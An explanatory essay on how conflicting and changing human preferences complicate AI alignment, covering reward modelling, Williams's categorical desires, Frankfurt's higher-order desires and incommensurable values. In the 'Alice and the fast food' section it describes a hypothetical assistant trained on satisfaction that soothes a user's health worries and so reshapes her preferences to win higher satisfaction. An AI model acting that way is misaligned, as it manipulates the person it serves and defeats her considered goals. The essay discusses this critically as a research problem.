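# Conflicting and changing human preferences, and what they mean for aligning AI

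## What does it mean for an AI system to be partly misaligned with a person?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. A person's wants conflict with one another and change over the years, but most alignment methods treat them as a single, fixed target. Wants also differ in kind. A few give a person a reason to go on living at all (the philosopher Bernard Williams called these categorical desires), while many, such as wanting lunch, matter only on the assumption that the person will be alive. A system can be both aligned and misaligned with the same person, because serving one of that person's wants can work against another.

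People also disagree with each other, and there is a large literature on how an AI system should weigh one person's wishes against another's. That problem is separate from the difficulties below, which arise even for a system with a single user.

### Desires, preferences, utility and values

A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be the case, and it tends to show in what a person does, feels and thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, she finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and her mind keeps going back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure,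 or by the belief that the thing is good. The theories differ on whether someone who orders a burger while thinking it a bad idea wants the burger. The person does on the action theory, but not on the simplest version of the belief theory.

A preference compares two things, as in "Nora prefers tea to coffee", whereas Nora can desire tea without comparing it to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also distinguishes preferences about one aspect of a choice from preferences all things considered. Someone choosing a design for a building may prefer one for its cost and another for its looks. Their all-things-considered preference is the result of weighing those two preferences, if weighing them gives a result.

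A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number u, such that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. In the simplest version, the numbers record only the order of the options, not how much pleasure each gives, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 900, 2, 1. Such a function can exist only if the preferences are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or ranks them equal) and transitive (whoever ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z). In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over gambles meet those two conditions and two more, a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice means maximising its expected value, the average weighted by probability.

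"Value" is the least precise of the four terms. Roughly, values are ideals or standards about what is good and worth promoting, such as honesty, freedom or health. Someone may prefer salad to chips because they value health, or just because they like salad. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment work tends to treat preferences as values made concrete, and that philosophers increasingly doubt this view.

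### How training turns judgements into a score

Where a task has no checkable right answer, developers of language models commonly train on human preferences. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI's behaviour by predicting human judgements of it. They assume that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator picking answer A over answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

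P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Then they train the language model, by trial and error, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common variant trains on the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

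Scores learned from comparisons leave out some information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains from a statistical perspective that comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Conflict within a person is also lost, because someone who is torn between two answers and picks each half the time, for strong and opposite reasons, ends up with the same pair of equal scores as someone who does not care.

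The formula also does not include time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model human preferences with one static reward function, although preferences change and AI systems may themselves change them. The practice relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify fitting a single score, but Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, can be circular when the options are complicated, and have many dimensions, which training reduces to one number. Fitting produces a score whether or not the conditions hold, and almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings.

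### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues open with a story about Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

Refusing to place the order satisfies Alice's earlier preference and frustrates her current one, while placing it does the reverse. A sensible assistant might compromise by asking whether she is sure or making her wait twenty minutes, but even a delay gives her less than she is asking for now and less than she was promised earlier.

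Alice's words alone may not show which of her two requests, if either, is the real one. Perhaps a doctor has told her that she is fine, so the old request no longer serves a purpose. Or perhaps it is late and she is hungry, which is the situation she had in mind when she asked the assistant to refuse.

"Partial misalignment" here means that an AI system serves some of a person's wants, or their wants at one time, while working against others. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Read literally, it also covers trivial cases, such as a person who gets tea and so goes without coffee. Those cases are harmless because the person has already weighed the two options and chosen one. The phrase is useful when the person has not decided, or has decided differently at different times. It also does not imply a malfunction or a mistake, such as ordering the wrong burger. Alice's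 assistant may understand both of her requests perfectly and carry out either one correctly.

In a second, more troubling version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health led to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice goes on eating badly, no longer feels guilty, and is truly satisfied. If asked at the end, she would say that the assistant had served her well, but at the beginning she would have found this outcome horrifying. Carroll and colleagues, who build a formal model of such cases, compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, with the added complication that the system's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

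### Would a different target help?

Preferences may be the wrong target for alignment. A well-known list in the philosophy of alignment includes six possible targets, and Alice's case is a fair test of each.

- **Instructions.** The system does what the person tells it to do. The standard worry is literalism: King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got it. Alice's trouble is different, because she has given two clear instructions that conflict.
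- **Intentions.** The system does what the person meant. This would have saved Midas. It does little for Alice, who meant both requests when she made them, and in general people can intend things out of ignorance or bad reasoning.
- **Revealed preferences.** The system works out what the person prefers from what the person does. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the inference needs contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also reflects addiction, and the low expectations of people who have learned to make do with little. An assistant that watched Alice eat might conclude that she does not much mind about her health.
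- **Idealised preferences.** The system does what the person would want with full information and sound reasoning. Somebody then has to design the filter that corrects the actual preferences. And Alice might know every relevant fact about her arteries and still want the chips.
- **Interests.** The system does what is best for the person, objectively speaking. This seems to favour refusing, until one notices that the usual accounts of well-being include autonomy alongside physical health.
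- **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as the person or the society defines that. A principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others would let Alice have her meal; a principle of holding people to their considered commitments would not. Someone has to choose between such principles.

An assistant aligned with Alice's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences still faces the same conflict. The other three targets might resolve it, but each requires a judgement that Alice has not made, about which errors to correct or how much her health should weigh against her freedom. Relying on such a judgement may be worthwhile, but the disagreement would then be about that judgement.

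### Misalignment by degrees

If no target satisfies all of Alice's preferences, whether her assistant is aligned doesn't seem to be a yes-or-no question. LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, drawing on economists' work on what happens when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and describes three axes along which it can be misaligned.

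The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal goal captures the real one. In LaCroix's example, predictive policing software is meant to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been more than where crimes occur. Heavily policed districts therefore look dangerous and receive still more police. The information axis concerns whether people can see and check what the system is doing. Even a system with a perfect objective can fail them if nobody can verify its output. The principals axis concerns whose goals the system serves. Improving alignment on one axis doesn't guarantee improvement on the others, and can make them worse. LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial", and that it is useful to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve that.

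LaCroix's principals are separate people and institutions: developers, companies, users, and members of the public. Alice's case fits the scheme if her earlier and later selves count as two principals. The comparison is imperfect, since two people can bargain with each other and the earlier Alice is no longer there to do so. Still, the axes show how much the two versions of her story differ. When Alice cancels her own request, the conflict lies on the principals axis alone. When the assistant soothes her, it lies on all three axes. Satisfaction has replaced health as the objective, Alice probably cannot see why the assistant is so reassuring, and the assistant serves her later self at the expense of her earlier one.

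LaCroix argues that no one can measure degrees of misalignment for complex objectives, because doing so would require a formal statement of the true objective, and anyone who had one would train on it in the first place. This seems too strong. A check can be far too slow or expensive to train on and still be informative, as asking Alice again in ten years would be. But the argument does rule out a scale on which her assistant scores, say, 80% aligned. LaCroix allows that narrow systems come much closer to full alignment, and cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. People can write down AlphaFold's objective, and few parties have a direct stake in it. A general assistant's objective can't be written down this way, and many parties have a stake in it, even when the assistant works for one person.

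### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether the research literature has settled what the target of alignment is. They began with four heavily cited papers on training language models and other AI systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment as a central concern. Two of the researchers scored each paper against a list of questions. The table gives some of the results, along with how often the scorers agreed on each question.

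| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither define nor describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last row bears most directly on Alice, but it is the weakest evidence. Agreement was 51%, which is not much better than chance. Under the scoring rules, a paper that doesn't explain how values change counts as treating them as static, so the figure combines papers that assume fixed values with papers that don't address the question. The researchers put overall agreement at about 85%, but the figures they print for fifteen questions average about 70%. The sampling also partly explains the high shares for preferences and utility maximisation. Papers that cite the founding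 works of preference-based training will tend to use it, and Smart and colleagues themselves say that the utility figure is unsurprising for this reason.

The finding about missing definitions looks more reliable because a review that used a different method found a similar problem. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a database of computer science publications and analysed 172 papers. They studied definitions of "value alignment" rather than of "values", and only one reader coded the texts. But they still found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", even though they had screened for papers that at least attempted one. They propose defining alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which at least allows for people changing their minds.

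Some researchers defend leaving the question open. Smart and colleagues quote one paper's assumption that nobody needs to solve the philosophy of human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. The assumption is reasonable for that purpose, because a catastrophe is bad on almost any account of what people value. But it doesn't help with Alice's order, where the assistant has to choose between two answers and neither leads to catastrophe.

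## How does a categorical desire differ from an ordinary preference?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that categorical desires explain why a person cares to be alive at all. Alice wants both good health and fast food, but neither of these wants explains that. Williams introduced the term in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay on whether anyone should want to live for ever, and developed it in *Persons, Character and Morality*, which he included in *Moral Luck* (1981).

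### The person who decides to live

Williams starts from the argument, made by Epicurus and his follower Lucretius, that death cannot be bad for the person who dies because nobody is left to suffer it. He answers that wanting something gives a person some reason to resist whatever would prevent it, and that death prevents much of what people want.

Many desires give a person no reason to stay alive. *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (Gorman, 2016) gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire is no reason to reach ninety, just as wanting to eat when hungry is no reason to stay alive and get hungry. Williams calls such desires conditional, because a person has them only on the assumption of being alive. If every desire were conditional, his answer to Lucretius would fail.

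To show that some are not, he imagines someone who foresees a great evil and rationally considers suicide. The argument has five steps.

1. While the person is deciding, it is an open question whether they will be alive.
2. A conditional desire applies only if the answer is yes. It can't help to determine the answer, any more than a liking for window seats can settle whether to take the train.
3. The person decides to go on living, and some desire moves them to do so.
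4. That desire has settled whether they will be alive, so it can't rest on the assumption that they will be.
5. The person therefore has at least one desire that is not conditional on being alive. This is a categorical desire.

Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because people also go on living out of habit or because they think they ought to. Williams allows the desire to be vague ("however general or inchoate"), but he doubts that a bare desire to stay alive would be enough. He thinks that once someone is seriously calculating whether to go on living, that desire needs support from a desire for something else. The argument establishes that if a desire settles the question, it is categorical, but not that everyone who is alive has such a desire.

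A desire can be categorical even if one must be alive to satisfy it. If someone wants to travel the world given that they will be alive anyway, the desire is conditional on being alive. If they want to stay alive in order to travel, it is categorical. Gorman suggests thinking of categorical desires as whatever completes the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can...".

*Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (Timmerman, 2015) defines a categorical desire as one that is not conditional on being alive and that gives the person a reason to continue living to ensure its satisfaction. A widow's wish to be buried beside her husband doesn't assume that she will be alive, but it isn't categorical because it gives her no reason to stay alive.

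Timmerman rejects the view that death is bad because it thwarts categorical desires. Timmerman argues that this view implies that if someone has died a bad death, failing to resuscitate them is not bad for them, and that it can't account for cases in which it is good to prevent someone from coming into existence. Timmerman prefers the more common view that death is bad because it deprives people of goods they would otherwise have had. If that is right, Williams has not explained what makes death bad. But his distinction could survive, since it concerns what moves a person deciding whether to live, which may differ from what makes death bad for them.

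### Ground projects

Most people who have a reason to live could not name a single desire that provides it. Williams writes about projects, and says a project plays a "ground role" when it gives someone a reason for living. *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021) lists the usual examples of being a loving partner, fighting for justice, and finishing one's book.

A violinist who loses the use of a hand may lose what Williams calls a ground project. She may still have a daughter to bring up, or the hope that something else will turn up. Williams says something can be a ground project even if losing it would not drive the person to suicide, and even if the person doesn't think it would. In general "there is a nexus of projects", and only losing all or most of them would remove the meaning from a life. This is much more believable than the idea that everyone lives for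 one thing, but it is also harder to test, because nobody can find out whether playing the violin was a ground project by checking whether she wants to live without it.

The idea of ground projects came from Williams's criticism of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* traces it to a 1973 essay in which Williams complained that utilitarians have too simple an idea of desire. People want the necessities of life and objects of taste, but they also have intellectual or creative pursuits. Some people are more serious about these pursuits than about objects of taste, and their commitment is, in Williams's phrase, "more individual and permeated with character" than their desire for necessities.

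The university handout *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023) sets out Williams's best-known illustration. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who is eager to do the work, and if he accepts, his family will benefit. A utilitarian is likely to tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this turns a person into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best overall decision, and treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add up.

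Piper notes that such projects may be altruistic, centre on one other person, or require self-sacrifice. Williams sees no contradiction in dying for a ground project. If the project requires the person's death, they can go on living only by leaving it unfulfilled. So a categorical desire can, in unusual circumstances, be a reason to die.

### Ranking and wanting

Unlike a desire, a preference involves comparing options. Some desires are categorical and others are conditional, and the same is true of preferences.

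| | Assumes that one will be alive | Does not assume it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire | To eat when hungry | To finish one's book |
| Preference | Tea over coffee at breakfast | Living to finish the book over dying sooner |

An ordinary preference, such as one for tea over coffee, differs from a categorical desire in both ways, which is probably why people treat the two contrasts as one.

A preference ranking can fail to show whether a desire is categorical, the difference that interested Williams. Suppose two novelists both rank finishing their book above leaving it unfinished. The book gives the first a reason to go on living, while the second writes to pass the evenings. A utility function defined only over futures in which they are alive could assign both novelists the same numbers. Adding death as an option helps a little, since it shows whether each would rather live. But the first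 novelist may also rank life without the book above death because she has other projects, so her ranking still doesn't show that the book is one of her reasons for living.

A conditional desire also differs from a preference that holds under a condition. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that having the desire implies having the preference, but not the other way round. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) illustrates this with chocolate. If you are going to be stuck with a craving for chocolate, you would presumably rather have some than not, but it doesn't follow that you now want chocolate, even conditionally. Asked in the comments what the desire adds, Bradley answered that it was hard to say exactly, but that it was "something 'warmer'", with more pull, like an urge. On this account, preferences result from urges, aversions, likes and judgements of value,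 and are not themselves fundamental states of mind.

Another commenter proposed a more formal answer, that perhaps someone with a conditional desire would rather have it satisfied than have its condition fail. That can't be right in general, because a person who wants aspirin if they get a headache does not prefer a headache with aspirin to no headache. Bradley's answer is vaguer but fits more cases.

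### What "categorical" does not mean

A categorical desire need not be a strong one. Someone with a toothache may want relief more than anything else, but that desire is still conditional. A mild curiosity about how one's grandchildren will turn out could be categorical.

A categorical desire need not be moral. For example, a person could live for revenge. Piper's definition of a ground project includes the possibility that it conflicts radically with morality.

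The word "categorical" also misleadingly suggests Kant. His categorical imperative binds people whatever they happen to want, so it doesn't depend on their having any particular desire. Williams's categorical desires are themselves things that people happen to want, and he calls them categorical because they aren't conditional on being alive. They are important in an essay where he attacks Kantian moral philosophy, partly by arguing that a purely impartial agent, stripped of everything particular, would have no motive to go on living.

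A categorical desire can still depend on conditions other than being alive. A father may want to live to see his daughter graduate, if she decides to go to university. His desire depends on her decision, but not on the assumption that he will be alive.

A categorical desire need not be permanent. Williams's argument about suicide concerns what moves a person at the moment of deciding, and he insists that people always view their lives "from now". A desire can settle today whether someone goes on living, even if it is gone in ten years.

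### Can one deal with a desire by getting rid of it?

Michael Green draws the distinction differently in *Williams on immortality*, his 2006 lecture notes from Pomona College. A person can satisfy some desires either by getting what they want or by getting rid of the desire. With an itch, for example, scratching it and waiting for it to fade are equally good. On his account, only getting its object will satisfy a categorical desire. Green wants to see the Grand Canyon, not just to be rid of the frustration of not having seen it.

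Green's test can show that a desire is not categorical, but it can't show that one is. If extinguishing a desire would satisfy it, so would death, and the desire can't be a reason to stay alive. Categorical desires can't be satisfied that way, but neither can many conditional ones. A pill that made Gorman's ninety-year-old indifferent to clothes would not give her the youthful wardrobe she wanted, and a hungry person may want a particular dish, not simply an end to hunger. Someone could also want to see the Grand Canyon itself, but only as a good way to spend a holiday while alive. In *The Makropulos Case*, Williams argues about desires in general that if people's only reason to get what they want were to avoid the unpleasantness of not getting it, every desire would be a desire to avoid its own frustration, which he calls absurd.

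McDaniel and Bradley treat desire as a relation between a person and two things, an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, like a conditional bet that nobody wins or loses. *Desires with Presuppositions* uses the example of wanting ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the appetite goes, the earlier desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Applied to Williams's distinction, the theory implies that death cancels desires that are conditional on being alive but frustrates categorical ones.

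The same post warns against treating too many desires as conditional. Someone who says they want tea if there is sugar probably just wants tea with sugar, so an empty sugar bowl thwarts the desire rather than cancelling it. The test is whether going without is bad from the person's own point of view. This matters for categorical desires because people often speak conditionally about what they live for. A dying man who says he would like to see his daughter married, "if I'm still here", is unlikely to think that his death would simply cancel the desire.

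### Elina Makropulos

Williams's best-known discussion of whether categorical desires last is about a fictional singer, Elina Makropulos. She is the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek and of Leoš Janáček's opera based on it. She took an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and emotionally cold, and she refuses another dose. Williams thinks the same would happen to anyone who lived long enough.

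He sets two conditions on wanting a very long future. I must be the one who lives it, and the life must offer some hope for the aims I now have in wanting to survive. The philosopher John Martin Fischer named these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. Taken literally, the second looks too strict, because no mortal has aims that take forever to achieve. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, reads it as requiring that later projects connect foreseeably with present ones.

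Williams then poses a dilemma. If Elina's character stays fixed, only so many things can interest her, and she will eventually exhaust them. If her character keeps changing, her distant future will have too little to do with anything she now cares about.

Aaron Smuts finds this far too demanding. He objects that Williams ignores the possibility of a life with "an evolving set of overlapping categorical desires", which many people already lead. Someone who loved football at ten, politics at thirty and her grandchildren at seventy had reasons to live throughout. Fischer objects to a double standard. Everyone is bored from time to time, and this doesn't make mortal lives less worth living, so he sees no reason why an immortal life must be free of boredom.

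Derek Parfit (1973) draws a distinction that helps locate the disagreement. Two stages of a life are connected if direct psychological links hold between them, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. They are continuous if a chain of such links joins them, even without a direct link. Smuts's overlapping desires provide continuity. The football fan and the grandmother she becomes may share no categorical desire, though each year of her life shares some with the next. Williams's second condition seems to require more than continuity. But he also says that a future "over the horizon" of someone's present interest might interest them again if they could picture the series of changes leading to it, which brings his view much closer to his critics'.

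### Gorman's reply

Gorman argues that Smuts and Fischer have misread Williams. A person can be bored with one thing or with everything, and the boredom can pass or be insurmountable. A coin collector who has lost interest in coins for good may take up gardening, and someone who finds a whole Sunday dull will probably feel better on Monday. The boredom that threatens Elina is with everything and will not pass, because she has run out of categorical desires and has nothing to return to. On this reading there is no double standard, because mortals usually die before they face this kind of boredom.

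The reply to Smuts is that, although new categorical desires can replace old ones, people can't adopt just any desire. Gorman compares interests adopted merely to keep life worth living with a passenger's interest in finding a seat on the plane to London, which matters to the passenger only as a means of getting there. A pursuit can give someone a reason to live only if they can identify with it, and what they can identify with depends on who they already are (Williams writes elsewhere, "I must deliberate from what I am").

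In a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), Altshuler explains that a person's projects help to constitute their character, which in turn shapes what they will consider doing. Some conclusions take the form "I must" or "I cannot", and the person discovers these more than chooses them. A man who finds that he can't defraud his friend can't drop that incapacity at will. This explains why categorical desires are often stable for long periods, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same.

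Williams's conclusion that immortality must become intolerable follows only if each person has a finite number of pursuits that they could ever take up in this way. This assumption is the weakest part of the reconstruction, because even if someone could come to care about only a few pursuits at any moment, taking one up can bring others within reach, and the sequence need not end. Gorman presents the limit as Williams's belief about human psychology and doesn't rely on it.

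Gorman rejects the claim that everyone would run out of categorical desires. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can satisfy that desire and still have it the next day. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will keep finding new occasions to do so. A person who had forgotten the piano might also return to it after a thousand years away, unless suspecting that they had done it all before made the effort feel futile. Whether someone would end up like Elina depends on their psychology, and Gorman thinks nobody has lived long enough to know whether they would.

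Gorman's concession matters more to the question of stability than the verdict on immortality does. On this reading, people can keep a reason to live without keeping any of their present categorical desires. They may have such a reason at every moment of their lives even if no single desire lasts throughout. Altshuler similarly distinguishes always wanting to go on living, which people may do for a succession of different reasons, from wanting to live always. The second would require wanting a future too strange for anyone to imagine now.

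Altshuler doubts that the dispute is purely about logic. People who imagine becoming someone who has abandoned everything they now live for may see that as a threat to their survival. Gradual change may not reassure them, since it may only mean losing what they value slowly. Yet people who look back on the same changes usually find that they remained themselves. Altshuler thinks most people take both views at different times. Deciding which view should guide a decision is part of the larger problem of weighing earlier selves against later ones.

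### Desires that change class

Categorical desires can also disappear without being replaced, and the person may still want the same thing. Altshuler describes a fervent desire for a second date that, after enough dates with enough people, becomes just something to do with a free Saturday night. The person still wants a date but no longer looks forward to being alive for it. Altshuler suspects that, given enough time, many or even all categorical desires could disappear in this way.

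What a person desires doesn't determine whether the desire is categorical or conditional. Connie Rosati, whose criticism Mitchell-Yellin reports, points out that a desire to finish one's book can be of either kind. Other examples in the literature support her point. Mitchell-Yellin gives a nice vacation as the object of a conditional desire, and Gorman gives travelling the world as the object of a categorical one.

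Gorman also mentions doubts about whether the two classes are mutually exclusive. For example, a retired cellist may live partly for her music and also play because she is alive and has an evening to fill. On McDaniel and Bradley's theory, these could be two desires with the same object but different conditions, which would keep the classes separate. But she would play the same pieces on the same evenings either way, and she might not be able to tell which desire led her to play.

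Mitchell-Yellin thinks the problem is deeper, because people can have a desire and feel alienated from it. If Elina has lost all her categorical desires, and keeping some of them over time is what makes her the same person, then the bored woman on stage is no longer Elina. If she still has them, they no longer give her reasons to live, and something other than desire must explain why. Adding a desire about her desires would not help, since she could be alienated from that one too. The first half of this dilemma depends on a contestable reading of Williams. Altshuler takes him to have had a much broader view of personal identity, on which Elina could lose every desire and still be Elina. The second half is harder to reject, because people do sometimes report wanting what they always wanted and no longer seeing the point of it.

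Mitchell-Yellin proposes replacing the desires in Williams's account with values. On this account, someone who values a thing is disposed to think it good, respond to it emotionally, see themselves as having reasons to do so, and be moved to protect or promote it. This set of dispositions is harder to lose than a single desire, and Mitchell-Yellin cites studies suggesting that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits than by any other trait. The main danger in a very long life would then come from changes in the world around the person. For example, a bookbinder could value her craft as much as ever but find that nobody makes the paper she needs.

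## How do one person's preferences conflict at a single moment?

A person can want two incompatible things at the same moment. They may want a drug and also want not to want it. They may care about two things they can't measure against each other. Or they may have a desire that gives them a reason to live, yet evening after evening act on desires that matter much less to them. A single score represents all of these conflicts badly, for different reasons.

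### Wanting not to want

A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare describes two drug addicts whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared in 1971. Both want to take the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. If the craving is strong enough, both take the drug, so someone who judged only by their behaviour would conclude that they want the same thing.

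Frankfurt explains the difference by sorting desires into levels. A first-order desire is for the drug, and a second-order desire is about one's own desires. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire should lead to action. Not every second-order desire is a volition, since a man curious about addiction might want to crave heroin without wanting to take any.

Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future orders for unhealthy food. She expects to want the food but doesn't want that desire to decide what she eats, so her request resembles a second-order volition. If second-order volitions show what a person really wants, the assistant should refuse the orders.

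Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire to act on, should have authority over other desires. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person might care as little about which of their second-order desires wins as a wanton, who has no second-order volitions, cares about which of his first-order desires wins. A third-order desire could settle the conflict, but the same question would arise about its authority.

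Frankfurt had seen this difficulty. He replied that someone who identifies decisively with a desire has thereby decided that no higher-level question remains. Watson finds this reply arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the regress should stop there. In his later articles, as the philosopher Scanlon notes, Frankfurt paid more attention to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order attitudes. But wholeheartedness describes people who have already settled the conflict, so it is little help with Alice late at night, when she may doubt her own rule.

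Watson thinks that a desire gets its authority from the person's values, whether it is a desire to do something or a desire about other desires. To value something is to judge it good, and people usually make such judgements about what to do, not about which of their desires should win. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. He sees no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him may still think that he is giving up something worthwhile. Any method that adds up a person's wants by strength will miss this difference, because it will give the squash player's urge some weight.

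Watson defines a person's values as the principles and aims that they would say define a good life if asked in a cool and honest moment. An assistant would find this hard to apply because, as Watson concedes, few people have such a worked-out view, and a strong desire can temporarily distort someone's judgement of what is good. Upbringing also leaves people with attitudes that sound like values. For example, someone may still feel that divorce is wicked when they no longer see any reason to stay married. A person's considered judgement can also be worse than their desires. Watson imagines a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. His values are clear, but it's far from obvious that an assistant should help him live by them.

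### Law or the clarinet

Even someone who knows exactly what they value may find that two of their values conflict and have no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose she prefers neither career to the other. If she ranked them equal, a small improvement to either would make her prefer it. But if the law career paid an extra £1,000 a year, she would prefer it to the original law career and still not prefer it to the clarinet career. So she doesn't rank the two original careers equal, and her preferences are incomplete.

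This is the small-improvement argument, and it shows why no utility function can represent her preferences. Since she prefers neither career to the other, the function must give law and the clarinet the same number. It must also give the better-paid law career a higher number than the original one, and so a higher number than the clarinet. But then the function represents her as preferring better-paid law to the clarinet, and she doesn't.

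A reward model trained on her choices would make predictable errors. Suppose she picks at random whenever she is torn, and picks better-paid law over the original law career 95% of the time. If the developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit predicts that she will choose better-paid law over the clarinet about 66% of the time, when she actually does so half the time. It also predicts that she will choose better-paid law over the original law career only about 79% of the time, instead of 95%.

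Some philosophers reply that she has a ranking of the careers but doesn't know what it is, or that "better" is a vague word and this is a borderline case. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". These views are about which career is better, but they suggest different responses from an assistant. More information about the careers could settle the matter if the woman is merely ignorant, but if she has a real gap in her preferences, she could know everything about both and still be torn.

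The argument also assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y, and ranks Y equal to Z, prefers X to Z. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument works exactly when preferences over the three options meet this consistency condition. Someone who rejects the condition can say that she ranks the clarinet equal to both law careers, even though she prefers one law career to the other. Her preferences would then be complete but not fully transitive. No utility function could represent them, because two options can't both have the same number as a third and different numbers from each other.

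In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest representing such gaps in a person's preferences explicitly, for example by giving each option several scores. Suppose law scores 6 for security and 2 for music, better-paid law scores 7 and 2, and the clarinet scores 3 and 8. If the woman prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, she prefers better-paid law to law and has no preference between either of them and the clarinet. This matches what she says, but it doesn't determine which career an assistant should help her pursue.

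An assistant that treats "no preference" as permission can also do harm. It might move her from better-paid law to the clarinet, and later from the clarinet to the original, lower-paid law career, because she objects to neither move. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a career she likes less than the one she started with.

### Choosing between urns

Such gaps are hard to test for, because someone who can't rank two options may behave just like someone who ranks them equal. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, found a way to separate the two. Their participants made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. They knew the mix in Urn A, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, but not the mix in Urn B, which stayed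 the same. Each time, they could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device would then pick the urn.

Someone who ranks the urns equal when Urn A offers a 40% chance of winning should prefer Urn A if that chance rises to 45% and Urn B if it falls to 35%. So under the standard models, nobody should choose indifference more than once. Of the 35 participants whose choices Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48% chose it at least twice, and more than a third chose it at least three times. The researchers had excluded another 20 people for making plainly inferior choices, such as picking Urn B when Urn A was certain to win, but including them gave similar results.

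Cettolin and Riedl suggest that people hold a range of beliefs about Urn B. Someone who thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 33% to 47% can't rank it against Urn A at 35%, 40% or 45%. When the researchers raised Urn B's prize to €20 for a new group, that group chose indifference at higher winning chances for Urn A, as this explanation predicts. It also predicts more such choices overall, but the increase was slight and not statistically significant.

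The researchers tested several other explanations. If people were just making mistakes when the options seemed close, they should have made the same mistakes when choosing between Urn A and a sure €7.50. But in that experiment, 90% chose indifference at most once. Another explanation is that people tend to distort probabilities, and so might treat 40% and 45% as the same. The researchers estimated each participant's distortion from how they valued 33 lotteries, and found it strong enough to have this effect in only 3 of the 17 people who had chosen indifference repeatedly.

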